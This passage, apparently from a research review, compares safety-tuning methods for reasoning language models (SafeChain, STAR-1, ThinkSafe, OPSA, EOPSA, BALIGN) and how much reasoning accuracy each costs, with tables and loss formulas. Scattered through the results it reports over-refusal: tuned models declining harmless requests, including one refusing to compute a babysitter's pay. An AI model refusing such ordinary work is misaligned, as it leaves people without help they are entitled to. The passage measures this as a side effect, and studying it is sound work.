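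The instruction to refuse is essential. For comparison, Lee and colleagues left it out and used SafeChain's filter, which keeps a request only if all five sampled answers are safe. A request that the model answers safely with probability α survives with probability α⁵, which is 77% when α is 0.95 and 8% when α is 0.6. Training on the surviving examples therefore mostly reinforces what the model already does. Lee and colleagues averaged the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest, so lower scores are better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training, 21.3 after training without the instruction, and 4.5 after training with it.

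The next table gives average accuracy on AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method.

| Model | Before safety tuning | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95% | 39.86% | 41.69% | 43.97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87% | 60.93% | 65.02% | 64.39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47% | 73.93% | 74.62% | 77.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08% | 78.68% | 78.59% | 78.42% |
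| Qwen3-14B | 82.56% | 79.06% | not tested | 82.12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.69% | 79.82% | not tested | 82.85% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77% | 53.54% | 52.20% | 57.30% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18% | 69.30% | 68.19% | 69.61% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68% | 64.07% | 64.51% | 67.57% |

Across the nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points with SafeChain's examples and rose by 0.8 with ThinkSafe's, which the models wrote themselves. STAR-1 lowered it by an average of 0.9 points across the seven models tested. ThinkSafe also had the best safety average on every model except R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 did better. The results favour self-written examples, but the differences are far smaller than in Xie and colleagues' experiments. No method in the table lowered any model's accuracy by more than about 5 points, so a better method had little loss to prevent.

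Qwen3-8B is an apparent counterexample, but its GPQA score before tuning was probably too low, perhaps because of the format of its answers. Its average across benchmarks rose from 76.08% to 78.68% with SafeChain's externally written answers, slightly more than with its own. However, all six training methods that Lee and colleagues tried on this model raised its GPQA score by at least 7 points, and it seems unlikely that six different kinds of safety tuning all improved its knowledge of science.

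Another study's measurements of the same untuned model support this interpretation. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 58.8% on GPQA and 95.5% on GSM8K, whereas Lee and colleagues had recorded 50.69% and 85.28%. In their tests, SafeChain lowered both scores slightly, to 56.4% and 94.0%. But it raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 82.93% to 92.68%, so externally written safety examples evidently don't always reduce performance.

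### What perplexity can show

Lee and colleagues also measured how unlikely each set of examples was under the model before training, using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on the model's own safety examples and 7.35 on STAR-1.

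The mismatch explanation predicts that training on STAR-1 should have reduced this model's reasoning accuracy much more than training on examples it wrote itself. Instead, its average accuracy rose from 64.87% to 65.02% with STAR-1 and fell to 64.39% with its own examples. The mismatch may have had little chance to do harm, because STAR-1 had only 1,000 examples and LoRA limits how far the weights can move. Even so, a large difference in perplexity did not predict a difference in reasoning in this case.

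Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of mismatch, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the examples as well as the KL divergence. In the three-response example above, the model's own refusals have an entropy of 0.33 and a divergence of 0.69, for a cross-entropy of 1.02. If a developer kept only the refusals in the model's usual wording, the entropy would be zero and the divergence 0.80, for a cross-entropy of 0.80. This more repetitive set would have a lower perplexity even though it is further from the model.

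Lee and colleagues' sampling method for the self-written examples probably widened the gap. They used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens. This lowers the perplexity of a model's text compared with ordinary sampling from the same model. To isolate the KL divergence, researchers would need to subtract the entropy, which requires the token probabilities of the model that wrote the examples.

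### Comparing different authors on the same requests

Fu and colleagues came closest to changing only who wrote the training answers. They fully fine-tuned two versions of each of five models on requests from SafeChain, one with SafeChain's original answers and the other with answers the model had written itself by the ThinkSafe method. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA and two programming tests.

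| Model | Before safety tuning | SafeChain's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72% | 39.05% | 44.32% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42% | 66.31% | 67.78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04% | 84.26% | 83.31% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23% | 59.80% | 57.61% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00% | 69.52% | 71.06% |
| Average | 68.3% | 63.8% | 64.8% |

Self-written answers preserved more accuracy than answers written by another model in three models and less in two. On average, they prevented about 1 point of a 4.5-point loss. If mismatch with another model's text were the main cause of the loss, replacing all of that text should have prevented much more of it.

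This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of self-written answers, because the models trained on them also became safer. Fu and colleagues combined harmful answers and wrong refusals into a single safety score, where higher is better. The average score rose from 67.2 to 74.5 after training on SafeChain's answers and to 85.7 after training on the models' own. Self-written answers thus improved safety more while reducing reasoning less, but they also made the models wrongly refuse about 10% of harmless requests, compared with less than 2% after training on SafeChain's answers.

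Yousaf and colleagues found a clearer benefit in models that reason about images as well as text. They took about 4,000 inputs from an existing safety dataset whose reasoning a stronger model had written. For each of two models, they trained one copy on the original responses and another on responses the model had written itself, using the same LoRA settings.

Before safety tuning, LLaVA-CoT averaged 61.5% accuracy on five tests and R1-OneVision averaged 63.1%. After training on the external responses, they averaged 61.1% and 58.2%, and after training on the self-written ones, 62.2% and 62.6%. The averages may hide part of the loss, because scores on one test, VizWizVQA, rose sharply after training on the external responses. This is perhaps because many of its questions have no answer and a cautious model does well on them. Without that test, average accuracy fell by 4.8 points for LLaVA-CoT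 and 8.6 for R1-OneVision with the external responses, and by less than 1 point for each model with the self-written ones.

With a simple instruction to refuse, LLaVA-CoT gave no harmful answers to requests in text, but it still gave them 51.5% of the time when the request appeared inside an image. Yousaf and colleagues therefore guided the model's reasoning and its final answer separately. Self-written examples require the model to recognise harm when prompted, and Lee and colleagues warn that their method may fail with base models that have had no safety training.

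Lee and colleagues also had models of similar size exchange examples. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote safety examples using the ThinkSafe method, then trained on the other's. Both lost reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, by far the largest drop in their published results for this model. A second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and an R1-Distill model with 7 billion parameters, also lowered both models' reasoning accuracy.

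The results fit the mismatch explanation better than the idea that a model takes on the ability of the model that wrote its examples. R1-Distill-1.5B was the weaker reasoner, averaging 53.77% before the exchange compared with 64.87% for Qwen3-1.7B, so Qwen3-1.7B may have learned to reason worse from its examples. But this can't easily explain the whole drop, since Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below R1-Distill-1.5B's original average. R1-Distill-1.5B also lost accuracy, even though its examples came from the better reasoner.

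But the difference in authorship can't by itself explain a drop of 22.6 points. SafeChain's answers also came from a DeepSeek model and responded to requests from the same collection, but training on them lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by only 3.9 points. Formatting may have contributed, because Qwen3 models mark the beginning and end of their reasoning, while R1-Distill models normally mark only the end. If the exchanged examples kept their original format, Qwen3-1.7B may have learned to begin its reasoning incorrectly.

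Training on examples a model wrote itself can also greatly reduce its performance. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from refusals written by Qwen3-4B, but left it in the answers to harmless requests, the model's average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The model had written all the remaining text, but it would seldom have answered without reasoning first, so the shortened examples were probably unlikely under its own distribution. They also taught it directly that it could skip its reasoning. The result therefore fits both the mismatch explanation and a simpler one based on the content of the examples.

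## Learning from the model's own attempts instead of fixed examples

Once training starts to change a model, examples it wrote beforehand no longer match the way it writes. On-policy training avoids this mismatch by having the model write new responses as it learns. Models trained this way on ordinary tasks usually lose fewer of their other abilities. The evidence for safety tuning is less consistent. One comparison found that on-policy training recovered most of the lost reasoning accuracy, but a later test of the same methods found no advantage.

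### Why a model's own examples go out of date

Suppose a model refuses half of harmful requests, and a developer trains it on 1,000 of its own refusals. After one pass, the model might refuse 95% of harmful requests. Further passes will teach it little about when to refuse, but they will keep moving its wording closer to those 1,000 examples.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how much it matters when a model writes its training examples, though for ordinary skills and not for safety. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop on other tasks. Models that learned to copy correct answers they had written before training forgot much more than models trained with reinforcement learning. But when two Qwen models wrote new answers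 before each pass through the data, they learned the task with little or no forgetting. The models wrote both the old and the new answers, so who wrote them can't by itself explain the difference in forgetting.

The tests of forgetting included two safety tests, so part of the measured drop was a loss of safety. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well.

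### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Supervised fine-tuning adds up the loss over every token of a response, including the many that have little to do with safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked the Llama 2 chat model how to break into a house. Its refusal was about 325 tokens long, but the first two or three words had already settled that it would refuse.

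The same model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety tuning needed to change little beyond the opening. The KL divergence between the base and chat models was also much higher in the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later.

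Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. For 500 of its responses to harmful requests, they compared the model's prediction at each token with the prediction it made when instructed to refuse. The difference between the two predictions peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was large for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and for formatting that begins a structured one, such as "Title".

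This concentration may come from how developers usually train models, since other training methods can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged preference training in stages, which made harmful text less likely throughout the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average effect was 2.7 times that of ordinary direct preference optimization.

### Scoring each token of a new attempt

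Fu and colleagues designed an on-policy method, OPSA, to address these two problems. The model responds to a request from SafeChain without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same request and response, preceded by an instruction. The instruction is to refuse and do nothing else if the request is harmful, or to answer directly, without refusing or adding disclaimers, if it is harmless. At each token, the loss is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's prediction and the model's own. The model then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

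For a request *x* with instruction *c*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the frozen copy. In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues weighted this divergence and its reverse equally.

The invented example below covers the first two tokens of a model's response to a harmful request. The model begins with "Sure" and a comma. For simplicity, only two tokens are possible at each position.

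| Position | The model's probabilities | The frozen copy's probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "Sure" 0.80, "Sorry" 0.20 | "Sure" 0.10, "Sorry" 0.90 | 1.146 |
| Second token, after "Sure" | comma 0.90, exclamation mark 0.10 | comma 0.85, exclamation mark 0.15 | 0.012 |

The first value is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.20}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.80}\approx 1.146$$

About 99% of the loss comes from the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". The punctuation adds very little, and would add nothing if the two predictions agreed on it. If the model is instead trained to copy a fixed example with a comma in that position, training keeps raising the comma's probability towards 1, although the original model would sometimes have used an exclamation mark. Over hundreds of tokens, such small changes could affect how the model writes about other subjects.

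The method works only if the instruction changes the frozen copy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions and measured each one's "flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers. This is weak evidence, because each model provides only three data points and the three instructions ranked in the same order each time.

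The team's detailed results suggest that over-refusal rose with the flip rate, although the team reported that it did not. In one test, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of the harmless requests after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% after training with the strongest. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 0% to 19.0%. These runs used only 96 harmful requests, and training on the full set caused less over-refusal in Qwen3-0.6B.

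### Results on five models

Fu and colleagues tested OPSA alongside SafeChain's answers and the models' own ThinkSafe answers, on the same requests and again with full fine-tuning. The figures below are the published scores averaged over the five models.

| Average over five models | Before safety tuning | SafeChain's answers | The model's own fixed answers | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all five tests | 68.28% | 63.79% | 64.82% | 67.85% |
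| HumanEval only | 67.07% | 66.59% | 61.83% | 70.49% |
| Reasoning without HumanEval | 68.59% | 63.09% | 65.56% | 67.19% |
| Harmful answers | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 7.0% |

When trained on SafeChain's answers, the models lost 4.5 points. Replacing those with the models' own answers recovered 1.0 point, and switching to OPSA recovered another 3.0. By this measure, changing the training procedure recovered about three times as much as changing who wrote the examples. Models trained with OPSA also gave the fewest harmful answers, and they over-refused less than models trained on fixed answers they had written themselves.

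However, this ranking depends on the programming test HumanEval. Without it, changing the author recovered 2.5 points and changing the procedure recovered 1.6. HumanEval may also be misleading, because Qwen3-8B's score on it rose by about 10 points both with SafeChain's answers and with OPSA. Safety tuning is unlikely to have taught the model that much programming, so the scoring program may instead have been able to parse more of its answers.

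A similar problem may affect GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.0% before tuning, 17.1% after training on SafeChain's answers, 19.7% after training on its own fixed answers and 26.4% with OPSA. As with MMLU-Pro in Xie and colleagues' tests, scores below the guessing rate suggest that some answers were unfinished or unreadable, perhaps because of the 4,096-token limit. Some of OPSA's advantage may therefore come from completing more answers within the limit and in the right format.

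Fu and colleagues also changed other things besides whether the responses were fixed. OPSA trains on the frozen copy's full prediction for each token, while ordinary fine-tuning trains on just the token in the example. OPSA also instructs the frozen copy to be helpful on harmless requests, which ThinkSafe does not do. The team could have isolated the effect of new attempts by applying the same token-by-token loss to fixed self-written responses, but they reported no such control. They also trained with only one random seed.

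The comparison is least informative for Qwen3-8B, which had little performance to recover because neither set of fixed answers lowered its average by as much as 1 point. The other 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-8B, lost 3.5 points when trained on SafeChain's answers, 1.9 when trained on fixed answers it had written itself, and 1.2 with OPSA. Most of the improvement in that model therefore came from replacing SafeChain's answers with its own fixed answers.

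### A second test of the same methods

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, used several methods, including ThinkSafe and OPSA, to train three reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They measured reasoning on mathematics, science and two programming tests. The figures below are averages of their published results for the three models.

| Method | Reasoning | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
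|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 68.0% | 57.0% | 0.9% |
| ThinkSafe (fixed self-written answers) | 66.4% | 81.0% | 3.2% |
| OPSA | 66.4% | 92.9% | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 88.1% | 9.7% |
| EOPSA without its two changes | 66.8% | 84.4% | 5.4% |
| EOPSA | 67.6% | 95.1% | 9.0% |

OPSA made the models much safer than ThinkSafe did but preserved no more of their reasoning ability. On Qwen3-1.7B, the only model both teams tested, OPSA led by 4.2 points in Fu and colleagues' results but trailed by 0.3 points in Liu and colleagues' results. The test conditions evidently differed, because the same untuned model scored 70.7% on HumanEval in the earlier study and 86.4% in the later one.

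The later comparison may favour ThinkSafe because Liu and colleagues used each method's official settings. Those would mean LoRA for ThinkSafe, whereas OPSA updates all of the model's weights. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of on-policy training.

Liu and colleagues designed EOPSA to remove the parts of the training signal that have nothing to do with safety. They found that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the KL divergence between the model and the copy instructed to refuse. But the instruction had changed the copy's style as well as its decisions, so 71% of those tokens were punctuation, grammatical words or others that they judged irrelevant to safety.

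The copy also became less reliable as the model's attempt grew longer, and after a lot of harmful text it often continued the harmful answer despite its instruction. EOPSA therefore stops each attempt after 128 tokens at first and allows up to 1,024 once the copy can turn at least 75% of attempts of that length into safe responses. It then uses a word list to find the tokens where the copy turns towards refusing or checking for harm, such as writing "But" where the model would write "First". Only these tokens, about 2% of the total, affect the weights.

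Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning accuracy was 62.8% before tuning and 60.5% after training on every token of long attempts. Accuracy was still 60.5% with shorter attempts alone, but it was 61.2% with the word list alone and 61.7% with both. These higher scores fit the idea that irrelevant tokens cause some of the loss. But scores on a single test often varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so differences this small are uncertain.

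The word list doesn't separate safety from style cleanly either. Training Qwen3-1.7B on only one class of supposedly irrelevant tokens still raised its share of safe responses from 54% to 76–79%, depending on the class.

EOPSA lowered average reasoning accuracy by only 0.5 points in a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.3 points in one with 32 billion. Liu and colleagues didn't test the other methods at these sizes, so those might have lowered accuracy just as little.

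Another of their experiments suggests that the frozen copy protects reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on every token in two runs, keeping the original copy throughout one and replacing it with the current model every 100 steps in the other. Replacing it raised safe responses from 83.5% to 91.6% but cut reasoning accuracy from 60.5% to 55.4%. The model learned from its own attempts in both runs, so on-policy training alone was not enough to preserve its abilities.

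### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an explanation for why on-policy training causes less forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning over many training settings. At the same score on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

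Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. The model can earn a reward only for answers it actually produces, so training raises the probability of correct answers that were already fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves it towards whichever correct answers the examples happen to contain. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to

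$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the model before training and *P*\* is the set of achievable models that always give a correct answer. If "correct" means "safe", this is the same kind of target as in Lee and colleagues' proof about ThinkSafe, where the closest safe distribution was the model's own filtered answers.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A network that already labelled a 4 as "4" could keep doing so under reinforcement learning, whereas fixed examples might teach it to answer "2". The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. For the language models, it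 explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Fixed examples did better than reinforcement learning when the researchers trained on the correct labels they had calculated to be closest to the original network's behaviour. Training on the outputs of a network that had already undergone reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. These results suggest that reinforcement learning helps mainly because it supplies suitable training targets. They support a broad form of the distribution-mismatch explanation, in which what matters about an example is how far it moves the model, regardless of who wrote it.

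Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this account. Models forgot a great deal when trained to copy correct answers that a model had written before training, even though such answers should be close to the ideal target. The team also found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting. One possible reason is that repeated passes over a limited sample teach the model those particular answers instead of the full range it would normally produce.

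Neither study tested safety tuning, and reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve reasoning when safety is the goal. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models that handle images as well as text. They measured reasoning with MathVista, a set of math problems that include images.

| Model | Before safety tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
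|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74.8% | 69.4% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 75.2% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 70.2% |

Neither of these on-policy methods beat supervised fine-tuning on this test, and for Qwen3-VL-4B both did clearly worse. The choice of teacher may partly explain the distillation results, since the models learned from the fine-tuned version, which had already lost accuracy. Reinforcement learning also made Qwen3-VL-4B over-refuse, even though the reward covered both helpfulness and safety. On one test, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 95.0% to 51.8%.

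Wen and colleagues also tried a method like OPSA on Qwen3-VL-4B, giving the copy a set of safety rules. The model became safer, but a judge preferred its answers for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The rules had made the copy's answers short and cautious, and the model learned to match them, so its own answers became short and formulaic.

To address this, they trained the copy on a mixture of safe answers and the original model's ordinary answers before using it as a teacher. With this teacher, on-policy distillation beat supervised fine-tuning on MathVista for all three models, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 72.7%. When they left the original model's answers out of the teacher's training data, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell to 64.6%, while safety stayed similar. So the teacher's fixed training data affected how much reasoning the student kept, even though the student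 learned entirely from its own attempts.

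## How many safety examples, which ones, and what they are mixed with

Developers who train on fixed examples can still choose how many to use, which ones to keep and what other data to mix with them. Careful selection improves safety more than it protects a model's other abilities, which depend more on the amount of safety training and on the ordinary examples mixed in.

### A thousand selected examples

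Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned five R1-Distill models on STAR-1's 1,000 carefully filtered examples. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four safety tests and average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

| R1-Distill model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
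| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, the share of safe responses rose by 40.0 percentage points and accuracy fell by 1.1. The 7B model had the largest loss, 3.0 points, which comes from 20 questions on the three smallest tests. Its scores on the two largest tests, MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, rose slightly.

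The same 1,000 examples lowered s1.1-7B's performance by about 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the text, so it was probably more familiar to the R1-Distill models, and Xie and colleagues' token limit may have exaggerated the loss. Either way, a 1-point loss on R1-Distill models doesn't show that STAR-1 would harm other models as little.

Wang and colleagues also compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, and with 1,000 examples from their own collection that GPT-4o had graded lower.

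| Training data | 1.5B: safe responses | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: safe responses | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 41.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1, lower grades | 76.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Training on 40 times as much SafeChain data raised the share of safe responses by only 4 to 5 points and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. STAR-1 made both models far safer than either version of SafeChain did, even though the full SafeChain set has almost 18 times as many harmful requests.

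Selecting examples improved reasoning much less than safety. STAR-1 preserved more accuracy than SafeChain in the smaller model and less in the larger one. Training on STAR-1 instead of the lower-graded examples raised the rate of safe responses by 12 points on average, but accuracy by only about half a point. None of GPT-4o's grading criteria measured an example's effect on a model's mathematical performance.

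The format of the examples also mattered. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1, the rate of safe responses from three reasoning models was 18.5 points lower than with the full examples. Three ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning, averaging 96.7% safe responses compared with 93.1% with it. Both kinds of model were thus safer when trained on examples that looked like their usual output. The team did not report accuracy on other tasks for this comparison.

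Adding the 915 harmless requests described earlier led two models to answer more of XSTest's harmless questions (78.1%, up from 68.9%). Safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, while accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. The gain in accuracy is too small to show that harmless requests protect reasoning.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also supports using small sets, reporting that 700 selected examples made models about as safe as the full set of 40,000 did. Reaching similar safety took 21,566 examples when they were selected by fixed rules and 5,616 when a language model judged them. The smallest set also preserved reasoning best, but it involved the least training, which could explain the result even if its examples were no better than the others.

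Larger safety sets can also increase over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that each addition of safety examples improved safety less than the one before, while wrong refusals on XSTest kept rising. *DataRx* (2026) found a similar trade-off in three models trained on school mathematics mixed with safety data. It also found large differences between safety datasets. A larger set does not make up for badly written responses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, explanations kept their advantage over refusals when the set grew from 256 examples to 2,048.

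### Predicting which examples will do damage

A filter could instead remove the examples most likely to damage other abilities. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, designed one called BALIGN for direct preference optimization. Its first measure is how much more likely the original model π₀ finds the preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> than the rejected one *y*<sub>l</sub>, per token:

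$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. The risk score is high when Δ is far from zero in either direction:

$$s=\alpha\max(0,-\Delta)+(1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta)$$

Kim and colleagues reason that a pair the model already ranks correctly teaches it little but still changes the weights, while a pair it ranks incorrectly requires a large change. They set α to 0.25 for Llama because positive margins did more damage in their tests. A pair with a Δ of 2 therefore scores 1.5, and a pair with a Δ of −2 scores 0.5.

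BALIGN also penalises pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. Preference training sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, so a large difference in length can outweigh the difference in quality. The last measure is how much vocabulary an example shares with general benchmark questions.

To test the measures separately, the team sorted Anthropic's public preference data by each measure in turn, split it into five equal groups, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each group. The table shows the average drop in score, in points, on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

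| Group | Sorted by margin | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The margin predicted the loss best, mainly by identifying the worst fifth of the data. Length difference predicted the loss roughly. Similarity to general text did not predict the loss, but it did predict how well the model learned the preferences, with a gain of 3.80 points in the least similar group and 1.67 points in the most similar.

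The result for the margin seems to contradict the distribution-mismatch explanation, because the model already favoured the preferred response in many of the riskiest pairs. The mismatch could still come from the rejected response, since a large positive margin can mean that this response is very unlikely. Preference training makes it even less likely, and training on unlikely text can change the weights a lot, whether it raises or lowers the text's probability. Kim and colleagues did not report the effects of the two responses separately, so their results don't show whether this happened.

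They then combined the three scores and kept the safest 5% of the data. These are the results for the harmlessness data. "Gain" is the increase in the share of new pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: ability lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gain | Qwen2.5 7B: ability lost | Qwen2.5 7B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,537 pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 | 8.06 |
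| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 | 3.46 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

For Llama, training on a random 5% of the data prevented almost as much of the loss as training on the selected 5%. The team trained for three passes in every case, so the full set required about 1,000 updates to the weights and the small sets about 50. Most of Llama's loss therefore came from the amount of training. Selection helped Qwen's abilities more, though Qwen's loss was already small. Both models benefited most clearly from selection by learning the preferences better, much as STAR-1's filter mainly improved safety.

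However, the gain is a weak measure of safety, because it compares the probabilities of two given responses and doesn't test what the model writes. Even after training on BALIGN's selection, Llama favoured the preferred response in only 56% of the harmlessness pairs.

### The same examples in different parts of the model

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, kept the training examples the same and predicted the damage from where in the model they changed the weights. The team sorted a model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, by how much safety training on each head should conflict with general ability. For a head *h*, the conflict score is

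$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}\cdot\exp\left(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The vectors *g* are the directions in which training on harmful requests and on general questions would move the head's weights. The first factor is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. To find the second factor, the team switched off each head in turn and ranked the heads from 0 to 1 by how much this changed general accuracy (*H̃*<sub>gen</sub>) and refusals (*H̃*<sub>safe</sub>). A head that matters more for general questions than for refusals gets a higher score.

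The calculation used 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 500 harmful requests. Cai and colleagues then divided each model's heads into four equal groups and trained one group at a time, using LoRA on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless. The figures below are average accuracy on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
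|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 76.9% | 35.5% |
| Highest conflict | 56.0% | 54.8% | 19.3% |
| Second group | 57.3% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
| Third group | 58.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Lowest conflict | 61.3% | 73.3% | 32.5% |
| All heads | 36.8% | 49.9% | 26.1% |

In every model, training the lowest-conflict heads did the least damage. Llama's safety scores were similar whichever group of heads the team trained, while Mistral's were a few points lower when the team trained the low-conflict heads. The correlation between a group's conflict score and the accuracy lost per point of safety gained was 0.95 for Llama and Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. Each correlation is based on only four groups, so it would have to be about 0.95 or higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

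The ranking also depends on the questions used to calculate it. When Cai and colleagues used mathematics problems from GSM8K instead of MMLU, the lowest-conflict group was no longer the best. Llama scored 63.4% on GSM8K after training on that group and 83.4% after training on the third group. They suggest that switching off a single head underestimates its role in a long calculation, because other heads can compensate.

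Some of the lost accuracy came from changes in how the models answered. After training on all heads, one model answered a word problem about frogs with a wrong number and no working, and refused to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes. Including harmless requests did not prevent this, even though they made up half the training examples. Llama lost between 5 and 29 points after training on the same 10,000 examples, depending on which heads the team trained, so the examples alone can't explain the loss.

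### Mixing safety examples with general data

OpenAI recovered part of InstructGPT's losses by mixing in pretraining text. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later tested mixtures for safety tuning in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They combined safety examples from the public SafeEdit dataset with one of three general instruction sets (OpenOrca, LIMA or UltraChat) and fully fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on each mixture.

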